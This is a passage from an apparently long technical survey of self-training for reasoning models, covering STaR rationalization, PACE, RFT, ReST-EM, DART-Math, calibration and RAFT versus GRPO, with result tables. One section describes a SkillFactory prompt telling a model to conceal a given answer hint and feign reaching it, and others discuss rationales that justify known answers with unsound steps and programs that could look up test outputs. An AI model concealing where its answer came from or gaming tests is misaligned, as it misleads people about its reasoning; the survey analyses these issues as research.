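The model's 72.5 percent on CommonsenseQA nearly matched the 73.0 percent scored by a fine-tuned GPT-3 about 30 times as large. The hints also helped indirectly. With rationalization, the model solved 78.2 percent of the training questions without a hint, compared with 69.7 percent in the run without rationalization.

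Rationalization helped more when the fine-tuning text left out the worked examples. Without them, Zelikman and colleagues found that rationalization raised accuracy from 60.9 percent to 69.9 percent, a gain of 9 points. With the worked examples included, the gain was 3.7 points. The worked examples could therefore provide part of the same benefit as the hints.

Zelikman and colleagues also had 20 crowdworkers rank rationales for CommonsenseQA questions that the model had answered correctly both before and after training. The workers were 30 percent more likely to rank the trained model's rationale above the untrained model's than the reverse. They preferred the trained model's rationales to human-written ones too, but many of the human ones were careless, and Zelikman and colleagues do not claim that the model reasons as well as humans. The trained model in this comparison had not used rationalization,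 so the result does not measure the quality of hinted rationales.

### Why hints hardly helped on GSM8K

On GSM8K, the run with rationalization scored 0.6 points higher than the run without it, a difference of about eight of the 1,319 test problems. It also had 46 rounds rather than 36, which could explain the difference on its own.

GPT-J rarely managed to use the hints on GSM8K. It failed 71.8 percent of the training problems without a hint, and hints recovered 0.5 percentage points, which is about 37 of the 7,473 problems and fewer than one in a hundred of the failures. In the final CommonsenseQA set, it failed 21.8 percent of the training questions without a hint, and hints recovered 8.5 percentage points, or 39 percent of the failures.

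Hints probably help more on some tasks than others because they give away different amounts of the solution. In addition problems, the digits of the sum appear one after another in the scratchpad, so the hint supplies a large part of every line. In CommonsenseQA, the hint identifies the option to justify, and one sentence of justification is usually enough. A GSM8K answer such as 18 does not show which numbers to combine, or in what order, over two to eight steps. A model that can solve almost none of these problems also seems unable to work backwards from the answer. Larger models can work backwards more often, but this also gives them more opportunity to write a convincing path to an answer they could not have found on their own.

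### Rationales that pass without explaining anything

A wrong line in an addition scratchpad nearly always produces a wrong sum, so the filter catches it. The filter is much less reliable on CommonsenseQA, where a random guess passes 20 percent of the time. Simple heuristics, such as choosing the option closest in meaning to the question, pass about 30 percent of the time. Zelikman and colleagues collected examples of rationales with correct answers and poor reasoning:

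- Some assert the answer without a reason. To a question about where one can gain knowledge other than from school or text, the model replied that the answer must be such a place and that "the answer is meeting".
- Some restate the question as a fact. Asked what might happen to a bottle after someone hits it and hurts their hand, the model wrote that the bottle is broken, and concluded "breaking".
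- Some give a true but irrelevant fact. The model supported "tree" as the place where a small dog might be barking by observing that squirrels are not small dogs.

The clearest failure came from runs in which Zelikman and colleagues also included hints in the training data to preserve the model's ability to rationalize. One question asks where Billy might have been while he waited for his wife to arrive from France. The options include an airport and a train station, and the reference answer is the train station. The model wrote that people can wait for flights at an airport, and therefore the answer is train station. It had learned that the hinted option is always right, regardless of the rationale.

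The loop also needs a model that starts above chance. GPT-2, an older and smaller model, could not get started even on addition. Tasks with two possible answers are difficult because half of all guesses pass the filter and add poor rationales to the training set. Zelikman and colleagues left open the problem of filtering out bad reasoning in such tasks.

### The objection to rationalization

The main objection to rationalization is that it makes the filter nearly useless where the model is weakest. A hint pushes $e$, the chance in the false-positive formula that an unsound solution passes, towards 1, because the model can copy the answer even if its steps are unsound. If 5 percent of solutions are sound, raising $e$ from 0.05 to 0.9 raises the unsound share of accepted solutions from 49 to 94 percent. The hint improves the data only if it also makes sound rationales much more common.

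Singh and colleagues left rationalization out of ReST-EM because it produced substantially more solutions with correct answers but incorrect reasoning in their preliminary experiments. They give no figures and do not describe the experiments, so their report supports the direction of the effect but not its size.

Some later work still gives the model the answer as a hint but tries to keep the hint out of the rationale. *SkillFactory* (2025) gives Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct the correct answer to questions that are too hard for it and instructs it never to mention the hint. The prompt suggests that the model write that something does not feel right, try again, and reason toward the hinted answer. A filter removes every response that contains the word "hint", but a rationale that depends on the answer still passes if it doesn't contain that word.

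### Regenerating the answer from the steps

Rao and colleagues propose a stricter check in PACE, their DPO training method. PACE samples two solutions to a problem. If both fail, PACE gives the model a failed attempt and the correct answer, and the model writes a corrected solution. The check then removes the final answer from the correction, gives the model the problem and the remaining steps, and has it regenerate the answer by greedy decoding. PACE discards the correction if the new answer differs from the correct one.

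This check tests whether the steps lead to the answer, so it would probably reject the train-station rationale, whose only step points to the airport. But false steps can also lead to the answer, so it would probably keep solution D from the sticker problem. With the answer removed, that rationale still includes the claims that each pack holds 6 stickers and that 3 × 6 = 18, and a model reading it would most likely answer 18.

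The answer may also remain in the steps after the final line is removed. In one of Rao and colleagues' examples, which converts a point to polar coordinates, the eighth step states the full coordinates and the final-answer line repeats them. Unless the check also removes that step, the model only has to copy the answer. The model can also ignore bad steps and solve the problem itself, although this is less likely on a problem it has just failed twice.

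Another example from Rao and colleagues shows a flawed correction. The problem is to find $|a+z|$, given that $(2+i)z = 1 + ai^3$ and $z$ is purely imaginary. Writing $z = bi$ and comparing the imaginary parts gives $2b = -a$. The correction has $2b = a$ instead, finds $b = -1$, and then sets $a = 2$, which contradicts its own equation. It still ends with the right answer, $\sqrt{5}$. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that minor logical errors remain. Their human reviewers examined ordinary sampled solutions, not the corrections that passed the check, so the share of false positives among those corrections is unknown.

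Their ablation on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gives the average accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks.

| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 17.9% |
| Full PACE method | 22.2% |
| PACE without the regeneration check | 21.0% |
| Two samples per problem, no corrections | 21.7% |
| Corrections written from the answer alone, without the failed attempt | 18.0% |
| Plain fine-tuning on the corrections, without DPO | 11.0% |

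The check improved the score by 1.2 points here. Without it, training with corrections did slightly worse than training without any, and adding it turned that loss into a gain of 0.5 points. That gain is no more than the variation between random seeds that Rao and colleagues report for the full method.

The result for corrections written from the answer alone is more relevant to STaR, whose hint is also just the answer. Writing corrections this way eliminated almost all the benefit of training. The ablation changes one component at a time, so the check was presumably still in place and did not prevent this loss. Plain fine-tuning on the corrections, which is even closer to STaR, left the model well below its starting point. Rao and colleagues attribute this to the missing contrast with failed solutions. These are single figures for one model, but they don't support the idea that regenerating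 the answer is enough.

The check appears to work better when the hint is false. Rao and colleagues replaced 20 percent of the reference answers with 0 and measured how often each method produced a solution that matched a false label. The rate was 4.9 percent for PACE, 4.3 percent for two samples without hints and 28.1 percent for 16 samples without hints. The model therefore did not simply rationalize whatever answer it received. However, 0 is an implausible answer to many problems, and the experiment did not include a version of PACE without the check.

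### Controlled tests of answer hints

The most direct evidence on rationalization comes from *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026). Lee and colleagues had Qwen3-8B, which already scores 95.2 percent on MATH-500, solve the same problems with two prompts, one containing only the problem and one that also gave the correct answer and asked for reasoning that arrives at it. They kept only correct solutions to the 935 problems solved under both prompts, then fine-tuned a separate copy of Qwen3-8B on each prompt's solutions with the same settings. For code, they used 379 MBPP problems and showed the model a reference program as the hint.

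| Benchmark | Trained on unhinted solutions | Trained on hinted solutions |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 95.4% | 90.5% |
| MATH-500 | 95.1% | 78.9% |
| AIME 2024–2025 | 71.7% | 44.4% |
| MBPP+ (code) | 68.3% | 58.8% |
| HumanEval+ (code) | 72.8% | 63.6% |
| MMLU (multiple choice) | 54.8% | 54.0% |
| GPQA-Diamond (multiple choice) | 37.6% | 40.2% |

All figures are averages over three training runs. The loss on MATH-500 was close to 16 points in every run, and it grew with difficulty, from zero on the easiest level to about 20 points on the two hardest. The code results are less certain. The loss on MBPP+, a version of MBPP with more tests, ranged from 5.3 to 11.9 points across runs, and the loss on HumanEval+ was only 1.6 times its standard error.

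Neither multiple-choice benchmark showed a clear difference. This fits the older results, since STaR's best evidence for rationalization outside addition came from CommonsenseQA, which is also multiple-choice. Lee and colleagues argue that choosing among options requires little derivation, so a hinted rationale can do less damage.

Hinted solutions were also shorter, which could have caused the loss. To test this, Lee and colleagues cut each unhinted solution to the length of its hinted counterpart while keeping the correct answer. The model trained on these scored 95.0 percent, so length does not explain the loss.

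A better explanation is that hinted rationales tended to state the answer earlier. In the hinted set, 47.4 percent gave the correct answer within the first fifth of the reasoning, against 26.6 percent in the unhinted set. After training, the same difference appeared on test problems, where the model had no answer to look at. The model trained on hinted solutions also failed to reach any answer within the token limit on 7.4 percent of problems, against 0.4 percent for the model trained on unhinted ones. Its training examples had started from a known answer, but on the test problems it had to search for one.

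Lee and colleagues then trained on only the 438 hinted rationales that stated the answer early. Accuracy on MATH-500 fell to 64.2 percent, compared with 94.0 percent after training on unhinted solutions to the same problems. Deleting the single line in which each hinted rationale first stated the answer raised accuracy to 88.8 percent, recovering 83 percent of the gap. Since these early statements caused most of the accuracy loss, the regeneration check needs to remove them as well as the final answer. Otherwise, a rationale could pass because it states the answer early.

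This harm differs from the one Singh and colleagues reported from false positives, which contain a wrong step. A rationale could be correct in every line and still teach the model to start from an answer it will not have. Lee and colleagues did not check the steps for errors, so their experiment does not show how much of the loss came from false reasoning.

The loss on MATH-500 depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. It fell from 16.2 to 4.3 points when the model could see the answer but was instructed to derive the solution first and reveal the answer only at the end. Two more neutral instructions reduced it to 1.3 and 0.7 points. Most of the loss therefore came from asking the model to reason toward the answer, as rationalization does.

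The loss also varied between models, from 1.2 to 29.8 points on MATH-500 across eight reasoning models trained on their own solutions. It was larger for models in which the hint caused a bigger increase in early answers (correlation 0.96). A developer could measure this increase on a small sample before training, but eight models are too few to predict the loss precisely.

### Hints as a last resort

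In their main experiment, Lee and colleagues give hints on problems that the model can already solve, whereas STaR gives them only on problems that the model fails. STaR's hinted rationales therefore add problems that would otherwise be missing from the training set, rather than replacing unhinted solutions.

Lee and colleagues tested this case separately by adding hinted solutions for failed problems to a set of unhinted ones. MATH-500 accuracy fell from 95.2 to 91.2 percent for Qwen3-8B and from 92.2 to 90.7 percent for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which had more room to improve. The latter model scored 79.6 percent before training, so the hinted examples removed part of a large gain. The losses are much smaller than in the main experiment, perhaps because the extra problems have some value. However, the extra problems did not make up for the hinted rationales in either model, though each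 result rests on one or two training runs.

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ExPO*, defend the use of hints for models that produce almost no correct solutions. Their method generates rationales from the problem and its answer, then uses them as the positive examples in DPO or in GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares several samples for the same problem. On the hardest level of MATH, where the starting model struggles most, they report better results with these rationales than with expert-written solutions.

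Their argument rests on two conditions for a useful training example. One is that the steps should make the correct answer more probable than the steps of competing solutions do. This is a graded version of Rao and colleagues' check, and it has the same weakness, since false steps can also make the right answer probable. The other is that the current model should find the whole solution reasonably probable. To show why, Zhou and colleagues approximate the effect of one training step of size $\alpha$ on expected correctness $J$:

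$$\Delta J \approx \alpha\, \nabla J(\theta)^{\top}\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

The right-hand side splits into a term for the training solution itself, which is proportional to its probability, and cross terms for all other correct solutions. Zhou and colleagues argue that the cross terms are negligible for improbable solutions, because gradients for dissimilar texts are nearly perpendicular in a space with billions of dimensions, and that training on an improbable solution therefore has little effect. But the training is mostly meant to improve performance on problems outside the training set, and any such improvement has to come through the cross terms that this argument neglects.

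The two groups disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because they compare hinted rationales with different things. Zhou and colleagues find that hinted rationales are closer to the model's own way of writing than expert solutions are, and better than the model's failed attempts. Lee and colleagues find them worse than the model's unhinted successes. The training methods differ too, since DPO and GRPO also lower the probability of failed solutions, while STaR trains only on the solutions it keeps. Lee and colleagues' test on failed problems is closest to STaR's use of hints, and in that test, the model trained without hinted rationales did better.

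## Experiments in mathematics with many samples per problem

A model that fails a problem on its first attempt may solve it on the tenth or the fiftieth. Drawing many samples can therefore produce solutions to hard problems without showing the model the answers. It can also produce several different solutions to problems the model solves easily, whereas human-written training sets usually have one per problem.

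### RFT on GSM8K

Yuan and colleagues tested this on the 7,473 training problems of GSM8K, using Meta's LLaMA and LLaMA 2 models. They fine-tuned each model on the human solutions, then drew 100 samples per problem from it at a temperature of 0.7. They discarded samples with wrong answers or calculations and kept one solution per distinct list of equations, choosing wordings that differed as much as possible.

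| | LLaMA-7B | LLaMA 2-7B | LLaMA-13B | LLaMA 2-13B | LLaMA-33B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy after training on human solutions | 35.9% | 41.6% | 43.0% | 50.0% | 54.6% |
| Accuracy after RFT on the model's own samples | 41.7% | 47.5% | 49.1% | 54.8% | 54.5% |
| Accuracy after RFT on samples pooled from the four smaller models | 49.3% | 50.3% | 52.1% | 55.4% | 56.5% |
| Correct solutions per problem, out of 100 | 53.3 | 60.8 | 62.5 | 71.6 | 88.7 |
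| Distinct solutions per problem | 5.25 | 5.19 | 5.26 | 5.29 | 2.78 |

The four smaller models gained between 4.8 and 6.1 points from RFT on their own samples. LLaMA-7B gained slightly more from RFT than it had from training on all of GSM8K's human solutions instead of half, which had raised its accuracy from 30.9 to 35.9 percent. Sampling from a 7B model took only about 10 GPU-hours, compared with 82,000 for pre-training LLaMA-7B.

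The 33B model did not gain at all. Its accuracy went from 54.6 to 54.5 percent, a difference of about one test problem.

### Why distinct solutions matter

The 33B model produced the most correct solutions of the five but the fewest distinct ones, so the number of correct solutions cannot explain which models gained. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the gains depend on the number of distinct solutions. They tested this by training on all the correct samples without removing duplicates, which gave about 400,000 examples instead of 47,000. With the larger set, three of the four smaller models scored 0.8 to 2.2 points lower, and only LLaMA-7B scored higher, by 1.9 points.

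One GSM8K problem is to calculate how much a babysitter earns in 50 minutes at $12 an hour. Some sampled solutions calculate the pay per minute and multiply it by 50, while others convert 50 minutes to a fraction of an hour and multiply that by 12. Training on another copy of the first method mostly raises the probability of a calculation the model is already likely to produce, while adding the second teaches it a different way to set up the problem, which may be easier on a new question. Models trained only on human solutions rarely found more than eight different correct calculations for a test problem in 100 attempts. They did so more often after RFT on the pooled samples.

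Accuracy is only loosely related to the number of distinct solutions. Increasing the samples per problem from 12 to 100 gave LLaMA-7B 5.25 distinct solutions instead of 2.20, but raised its accuracy only from 41.6 to 41.7 percent. The other three models gained 1.1 to 2.2 points from the same change. Extra solutions add no new problems to the training data, so returns diminish even when every solution is different.

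Pooling had a much larger effect on LLaMA-7B, which reached 49.3 percent. The pool contained 12.84 distinct solutions per problem, but some came from stronger models, so part of this gain probably came from distillation. Stronger models also gained less from the pool, which supports this explanation. Compared with RFT on each model's own samples, the pool added 7.6 points for LLaMA-7B, about 3 points for the two models in the middle and only 0.6 points for LLaMA 2-13B, the strongest of the four contributors.

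The 33B model is a better test of diversity because all four contributors were weaker. Their solutions raised its score from 54.6 to 56.5 percent, and to 57.9 percent when Yuan and colleagues added its own samples to the pool. A stronger model can therefore learn from the varied solutions of weaker ones. With 1,319 test problems, the standard error of each score is about 1.4 points, so the gain to 56.5 percent could be partly chance. The effect almost disappeared at 65 billion parameters, where the two pools gave 59.0 and 59.7 percent, against 59.3 percent for human solutions alone.

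### ReST-EM on MATH

Singh and colleagues used a harder set, the 7,500 training problems of MATH. They drew 32 samples per problem from Google's PaLM 2 models, kept at most 10 correct ones and did not train on the human solutions. Accuracy on the test problems rose by 5.94 points for PaLM 2-S and 6.34 points for the larger PaLM 2-L. Both models also improved on GSM8K, which was not used in training, and PaLM 2-L showed no major loss on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 23 varied reasoning tasks.

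Repeating the loop helped a little. PaLM 2-L scored 41 percent after the second round and 41.9 percent after the third. To test whether the extra rounds helped only by adding data, Singh and colleagues also ran a single round with three times as many solutions per problem, which scored 40.3 percent. New samples from an improved model were apparently more useful than additional samples from the original one. This fits the derivation in which old samples become a poorer guide as the model changes, but the difference is only 1.6 points, and each score comes from a single run. In another test, training on 4,000 problems gave a slightly lower score than training on 2,000, which Singh and colleagues take as a sign of variation between runs. They considered repeated runs too expensive.

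Running more rounds on the same problems also has limited benefit. Accuracy on the training problems rose by about the same amount in every round, while most of the gain on the test problems came in the first. Singh and colleagues suspect that the model was overfitting.

Models trained on their own solutions did better than models trained on human ones, but this comparison favours ReST-EM, which can supply up to ten solutions per problem where MATH has one. Singh and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with one solution per problem. They took the roughly 5,000 problems with at least one correct model-written solution, and trained one copy of PaLM 2-L on the human solutions and another on one randomly chosen model solution to each problem. The model solutions still gave the better result.

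Singh and colleagues suggest that a model learns more easily from text that resembles its own. Another possible reason is that human solutions skip steps. *DART-Math* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes the human solutions in GSM8K and MATH as less detailed and less useful for training than synthetic ones. The matched comparison does not distinguish between these explanations.

Singh and colleagues found that training PaLM 2-L on its own correct solutions raised pass@$k$ at every $k$ they tested, usually by the most at $k=1$. Pass@$k$ for large $k$ might not have risen if training had only made the model more consistent on problems it could already solve. Training also raised the accuracy of the most common answer among 64 samples from 44.02 to 48.82 percent. The gains were largest on problems that the original model solved between 25 and 75 percent of the time. Training therefore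 made new problems solvable within a given number of attempts, but it mostly made occasional successes more frequent.

### Why the two experiments disagree about model size

Yuan and colleagues found that larger models gained less, whereas Singh and colleagues found that they gained more. The evidence for the second finding is weak because only two models were compared on each benchmark, and the larger model's gain was bigger by only 0.4 points on MATH and 0.8 points on APPS. It is safer to conclude only that the gain did not shrink with size. The decline in Yuan and colleagues' results, from 5.8 points to none, is much clearer and needs an explanation.

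Yuan and colleagues measured the gain from rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT) against models already fine-tuned on human solutions, which had less room to improve. Measured instead from the pre-trained models with eight worked examples in the prompt, LLaMA-7B gained 30.7 points and LLaMA-33B gained 18.9, so the choice of baseline does not explain why the larger model gained less.

A more likely cause is memorization. Yuan and colleagues sampled from models they had just trained on human solutions to the same problems. The 33B model passed 88.7 percent of the time on those problems but solved only 54.6 percent of the test problems, which suggests that many of its samples repeated its training data. Singh and colleagues sampled from a pre-trained model with a few examples in the prompt, so in the first round the model had not recently been trained on the solutions. MATH was also harder for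 PaLM 2-L than GSM8K was for LLaMA-33B, so PaLM 2-L had more to learn from the training problems.

This explanation is an inference, since neither group changed only the sampler or only the problem set. The pooled data support it, because the 33B model did improve on the same GSM8K problems once its training data included solutions from other models.

### Whether sampling at a temperature of 0.7 does harm

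Zelikman and colleagues found that sampling at temperatures of 0.5 and 0.7 made STaR worse, while RFT and ReST-EM both use a temperature of 0.7. Differences in the experiments' starting models, pass rates and filters probably explain the conflict.

STaR started from GPT-J, which solved 3.1 percent of GSM8K test problems with worked examples in the prompt. In Yuan and colleagues' experiments, 53.3 percent of even the weakest model's samples passed the filter, although they came from training problems whose human solutions the model had seen. The false-positive formula shows how much this difference could matter. If 5 percent of unsound solutions pass the filter and 3 percent of all samples are sound, 62 percent of the accepted solutions are unsound. If half of all samples are sound, only 5 percent of the accepted solutions are unsound. These rates are invented, but they show how the same temperature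 could ruin one training set and improve another.

The filters differed too. Zelikman and colleagues checked only the final answer, and at higher temperatures GPT-J's written calculations became meaningless. Yuan and colleagues recomputed every calculation, which would have removed many such solutions, and they kept the human solutions in the training set. Singh and colleagues neither recomputed calculations nor kept human solutions on MATH, but their models still improved over several rounds. The strength of the starting model therefore seems to matter more than the arithmetic check. This is also an inference, because no group compared temperatures while varying the starting model or the filter.

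A temperature of 0.7 may be too low for a strong model. When Yuan and colleagues raised it to 1.0 for LLaMA-33B, the number of correct solutions per problem fell from 88.7 to 82.4, while the number of distinct ones rose from 2.78 to 4.77. They do not report the accuracy of a model trained on these samples.

### The bias towards easy problems

Drawing the same number of samples for every problem gives easy problems more training examples, because more of their samples are correct. Tong and colleagues measured this bias in MetaMathQA, a widely used training set that its developers built partly by sampling solutions to MATH problems from GPT-3.5. MetaMathQA had no new solution for 51.1 percent of the problems at the hardest of MATH's five levels. That level has more training problems than any other but supplied only 10.5 percent of the sampled solutions.

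Most of the missing solutions are within reach. Tong and colleagues found that DeepSeekMath-7B-RL, a small model trained for mathematics, could solve over 90 percent of the MATH-500 problems at least once when it had more than 100 attempts at each. They therefore replaced a fixed number of samples with a target number of correct solutions, in two versions:

- **Uniform.** Sample until each problem has 40 correct solutions.
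- **Proportional to difficulty.** Estimate each problem's difficulty by the share of samples that fail, and sample until its number of correct solutions is proportional to that share. The hardest problems receive 192 and the easiest at least one.

A limit on the number of attempts prevents endless sampling on problems the model cannot solve. Tong and colleagues used DeepSeekMath-7B-RL to produce about 590,000 solutions to MATH and GSM8K problems with each version. They produced about the same number with equal sampling. They trained four other models on each set, so these experiments are distillation. The table gives accuracy on MATH.

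| Model trained | Equal sampling | Uniform | Proportional to difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 38.7% | 43.5% | 45.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | 39.7% | 45.3% | 46.6% |
| Llama-3-70B | 53.1% | 54.9% | 56.1% |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 53.0% | 52.9% | 53.6% |

Since the sets are the same size, the gains come from the choice of problems rather than extra data. On GSM8K, where most test problems are easy, the proportional version scored 0.6 to 1.4 points lower than equal sampling.

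Hard problems also needed more than one solution each. Adding a single solution for every problem that equal sampling had missed made little difference on MATH. In small training sets, however, guaranteeing at least one solution to each easy problem raised accuracy on GSM8K by about 8 points.

The weakest result was for DeepSeekMath-7B, which gained almost nothing on MATH. This result is the most relevant to self-training because the model belongs to the same family as the sampler. Tong and colleagues think that the model had already learned most of what it could from these problems during its extensive mathematical pre-training, so new problems would help it more than new solutions.

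The method also takes a lot of computation. Tong and colleagues drew about 150 million samples, which took 160 GPU-days. They estimate that about 15 million would have been enough for 90 percent of the problems to reach their targets in the proportional version. They checked only final answers, so the solutions to the hardest problems probably included many false positives, but accuracy on MATH still improved.

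Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Phase LLM Reasoning*, use a rule that requires less sampling. They draw 2 samples for every problem, then 10 more for those still unsolved, then 100 more for any that remain. Before any further selection, this yields an average of 3.3 correct solutions for a problem with a 5 percent pass rate and 1.9 for one with a 90 percent pass rate. The rule reverses the usual bias toward easy problems, with little extra sampling on them.

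The results show little benefit. Liu and colleagues first trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on long solutions that included self-checking and revision, then added the solutions from this sampling procedure. Accuracy rose from 75.4 to 76.0 percent on MATH-500 and from 90.6 to 91.1 percent on GSM8K, but fell on three of the seven benchmarks. Training the original model on the sampled solutions alone raised MATH-500 accuracy from 74.2 to 74.4 percent and lowered GSM8K accuracy by 1.1 points. They did not compare the rule with equal sampling, so the rule's contribution is unknown.

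The choice of model may explain part of this. According to *Dynamic Sampling that Adapts* (2025), RFT typically improves pre-trained models but not instruction-tuned ones such as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. On a pre-trained Qwen mathematics model, ordinary RFT raised MATH accuracy from 64.0 to 68.4 percent, and selecting problems by how difficult they were for that model raised it to 71.2 percent. Difficulty ratings from an outside scoring model often made results worse. These findings suggest that measuring difficulty separately for each trained model could help more than using failure rates from a different model, which did help in *DART-Math*. Tong and colleagues left that for later work.

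*Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL* varies the number of samples during training in repeated RFT and reports that this also improves reinforcement-learning methods.

### Calibration

Training only on correct solutions could make a model overconfident, because it never sees an example of its own failures. Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *EpiCaR*, argue that this is a general cost of methods such as STaR. They ask the model whether its answer is correct and take the probability of "yes", relative to "yes" and "no" together, as its confidence. Then they sort the answers into $M$ groups by confidence and compute the expected calibration error,

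$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\, \big|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\big|,$$

where $B_m$ is a group of answers, $N$ is the total number, and acc and conf are the group's accuracy and average confidence. A model that is 90 percent confident in every answer and right 40 percent of the time has an error of 0.5.

Yeom and colleagues trained six models on MATH for three rounds, using only correct solutions.

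| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Calibration error before | Calibration error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-1B | 3.3% | 3.5% | 0.841 | 0.838 |
| Llama-3-3B | 7.6% | 7.4% | 0.376 | 0.382 |
| Llama-3-8B | 13.3% | 13.5% | 0.496 | 0.494 |
| Qwen-3-1.7B | 41.4% | 38.2% | 0.101 | 0.124 |
| Qwen-3-4B | 40.7% | 43.2% | 0.093 | 0.273 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 45.9% | 49.5% | 0.196 | 0.179 |

Only Qwen-3-4B had a large increase in calibration error, and the same training reduced that model's error from 0.364 to 0.099 on GSM8K. On MATH, confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better after training for four of the six models. These results do not support a general loss of calibration. The benefit of this kind of training can also be small, since accuracy rose by more than a point for only two models.

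The evidence for the remedy that Yeom and colleagues propose is stronger than the evidence for the problem. They add a second training task in which the model labels its own solutions, including the failed ones, as correct or incorrect. Compared with training on correct solutions alone, this made all six models better at separating right from wrong answers and made five more accurate. Calibration error fell for four models and rose for the other two, the smallest in each family.

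### Correct samples only, compared with reinforcement learning

RFT discards failed samples, while most reinforcement-learning methods train the model to make them less likely. In *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) measured how much training on failed samples adds. They used RAFT (reward-ranked fine-tuning), a version of RFT that works in small steps. In each step, they drew 4 samples for each of 1,024 problems, kept the correct ones and updated the current model on them. They then used the updated model to generate the next step's samples. The problems came from NuminaMath, a collection of about 860,000 problems ranging from school exercises to olympiads.

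They compared RAFT with several alternatives. Reinforce gives each correct sample a reward of 1 and each wrong one −1. PPO (proximal policy optimization) trains a second network to estimate the expected reward. GRPO does without that network and compares each sample's reward $r_i$ with the others for the same problem:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_n)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_n)}$$

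With one correct sample in four, GRPO gives the correct one a weight of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. With three correct samples in four, it gives each correct one 0.58 and the wrong one −1.73. It thus gives the most weight to rare successes and rare failures, while RAFT gives every correct sample a weight of 1 and every wrong one 0.

RAFT++ is a variant of RAFT that limits how much the model can change on each batch. It maximises $\min(s_t, 1+\epsilon)$ over the tokens of correct samples, where $s_t$ is a token's current probability divided by its probability when the sample was drawn. Once a token has become $1+\epsilon$ times as probable, it no longer affects the update.

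Xiong and colleagues tuned each method separately and averaged accuracy over MATH-500 and two harder benchmarks, Minerva Math and OlympiadBench, with 16 samples per problem.

| Method | Uses wrong samples | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | | 23.6% | 13.1% |
| RAFT | No | 52.3% | 25.9% |
| RAFT++ | No | 56.1% | 27.6% |
| Iterative DPO | Yes | 48.8% | Not reported |
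| Reinforce | Yes | 53.9% | 24.2% |
| PPO | Yes | 52.5% | 26.9% |
| GRPO | Yes | 56.3% | 28.4% |

Plain RAFT scored 4.0 points below GRPO on the Qwen model and 2.5 points below it on the Llama model. RAFT++, which uses no wrong samples, reduced these gaps to 0.2 and 0.8 points. Most of the difference between RAFT and GRPO therefore came from how they handle slightly out-of-date samples, and little came from learning from wrong samples. Xiong and colleagues do not report variation between runs, so the order of the top methods is uncertain.

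Xiong and colleagues also tried weighting tokens by $s_t$ without limiting it, which did worse than plain RAFT. They suggest that the ratio seldom moves far from 1, but that the few large updates destabilise training.

In Xiong and colleagues' ablations on the Llama model, removing problems with no correct sample improved Reinforce more than any other change, while dividing by the standard deviation, as GRPO does, added little. When every sample is wrong, Reinforce can only make those samples less likely, with no correct example to learn from. GRPO subtracts the mean reward, which in this case leaves zero for every sample, so these problems have no effect on training. RFT's correctness filter also removes them, so RFT already includes what Xiong and colleagues identify as GRPO's main advantage over Reinforce.

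Wrong samples do seem to help in long training runs. RAFT++ learned faster than GRPO at first, but slowed down after about 100 steps and fell behind. Over the same period, its entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, dropped quickly. A model with low entropy writes nearly the same solution every time, so further sampling finds few new ones. LLaMA-33B had a similar problem on GSM8K, though probably because it had memorized human solutions.

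Xiong and colleagues attribute the slowdown to this loss of exploration. They tested the idea by raising the upper limit on $s_t$ to 1.28, which lets improbable tokens gain probability faster. Entropy then stayed more stable, and RAFT++ did better late in training, so a model may be able to get some of the benefit of wrong samples without training on them. This evidence applies to RAFT, which resamples frequently. Yuan and colleagues ran RFT as a single large round, which cannot replace its samples as the model changes, and Xiong and colleagues did not compare that version with GRPO.

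## Experiments in code with unit tests as the filter

Answer checkers for mathematics check only the final answer, whereas unit tests run the whole program and can detect a mistake anywhere in it. They miss any mistake that their inputs don't trigger, so the filter's reliability depends on the tests. Competition organisers, software developers and language models have all written tests for this purpose, and researchers have found serious gaps in tests from all three sources.

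### What a pass shows

Many of the training problems come from programming-competition websites. Each problem description includes a few example tests, and the site runs further hidden tests on every submitted program. The training problems in CodeContests, a collection DeepMind built for its competitive-programming system AlphaCode, have an average of 2 example tests and 14.8 hidden ones, according to *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022). Hidden tests are harder to cheat, since a model that can see all the tests could write a program that only looks up the expected outputs.

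The filter runs each program in a sandbox and stops it if it exceeds a time or memory limit, for example 2 seconds or 256 MB for a competition problem. The time limit ends infinite loops and also rejects algorithms that are too slow for large inputs. The verdict should also be the same on every run. Python can iterate over a set in a different order from one run to the next, so Haluptzok, Bowers and Kalai (2022), in *Language Models Can Teach Themselves to Program Better*, fixed the random seed that controls this order.

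Passing the unit tests shows that a program produced the expected outputs for the tested inputs within the resource limits. The program may still be wrong for other inputs or too slow for larger ones. Additional tests can reveal these failures, so false positives are easier to measure in code than in mathematics, where rechecking the final answer cannot reveal a wrong step.

### A wrong function that passes three tests

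One HumanEval task asks for the elements that two lists have in common, sorted and without repeats. Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, show a function by ChatGPT that contains a subtle mistake. This shorter function makes the same one:

```python
def common(l1, l2):
    shared = sorted(x for x in l1 if x in l2)
    return list(set(shared))
```

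The first step sorts the shared elements. The second removes repeats by converting the list to a set, which does not keep its elements in order. The first three tests below use HumanEval's inputs, and the fourth uses an input that Liu and colleagues added.

| First list | Second list | Expected | Returned | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 3, 2, 8 | empty | empty | empty | Pass |
| 5, 3, 2, 8 | 3, 2 | 2, 3 | 2, 3 | Pass |
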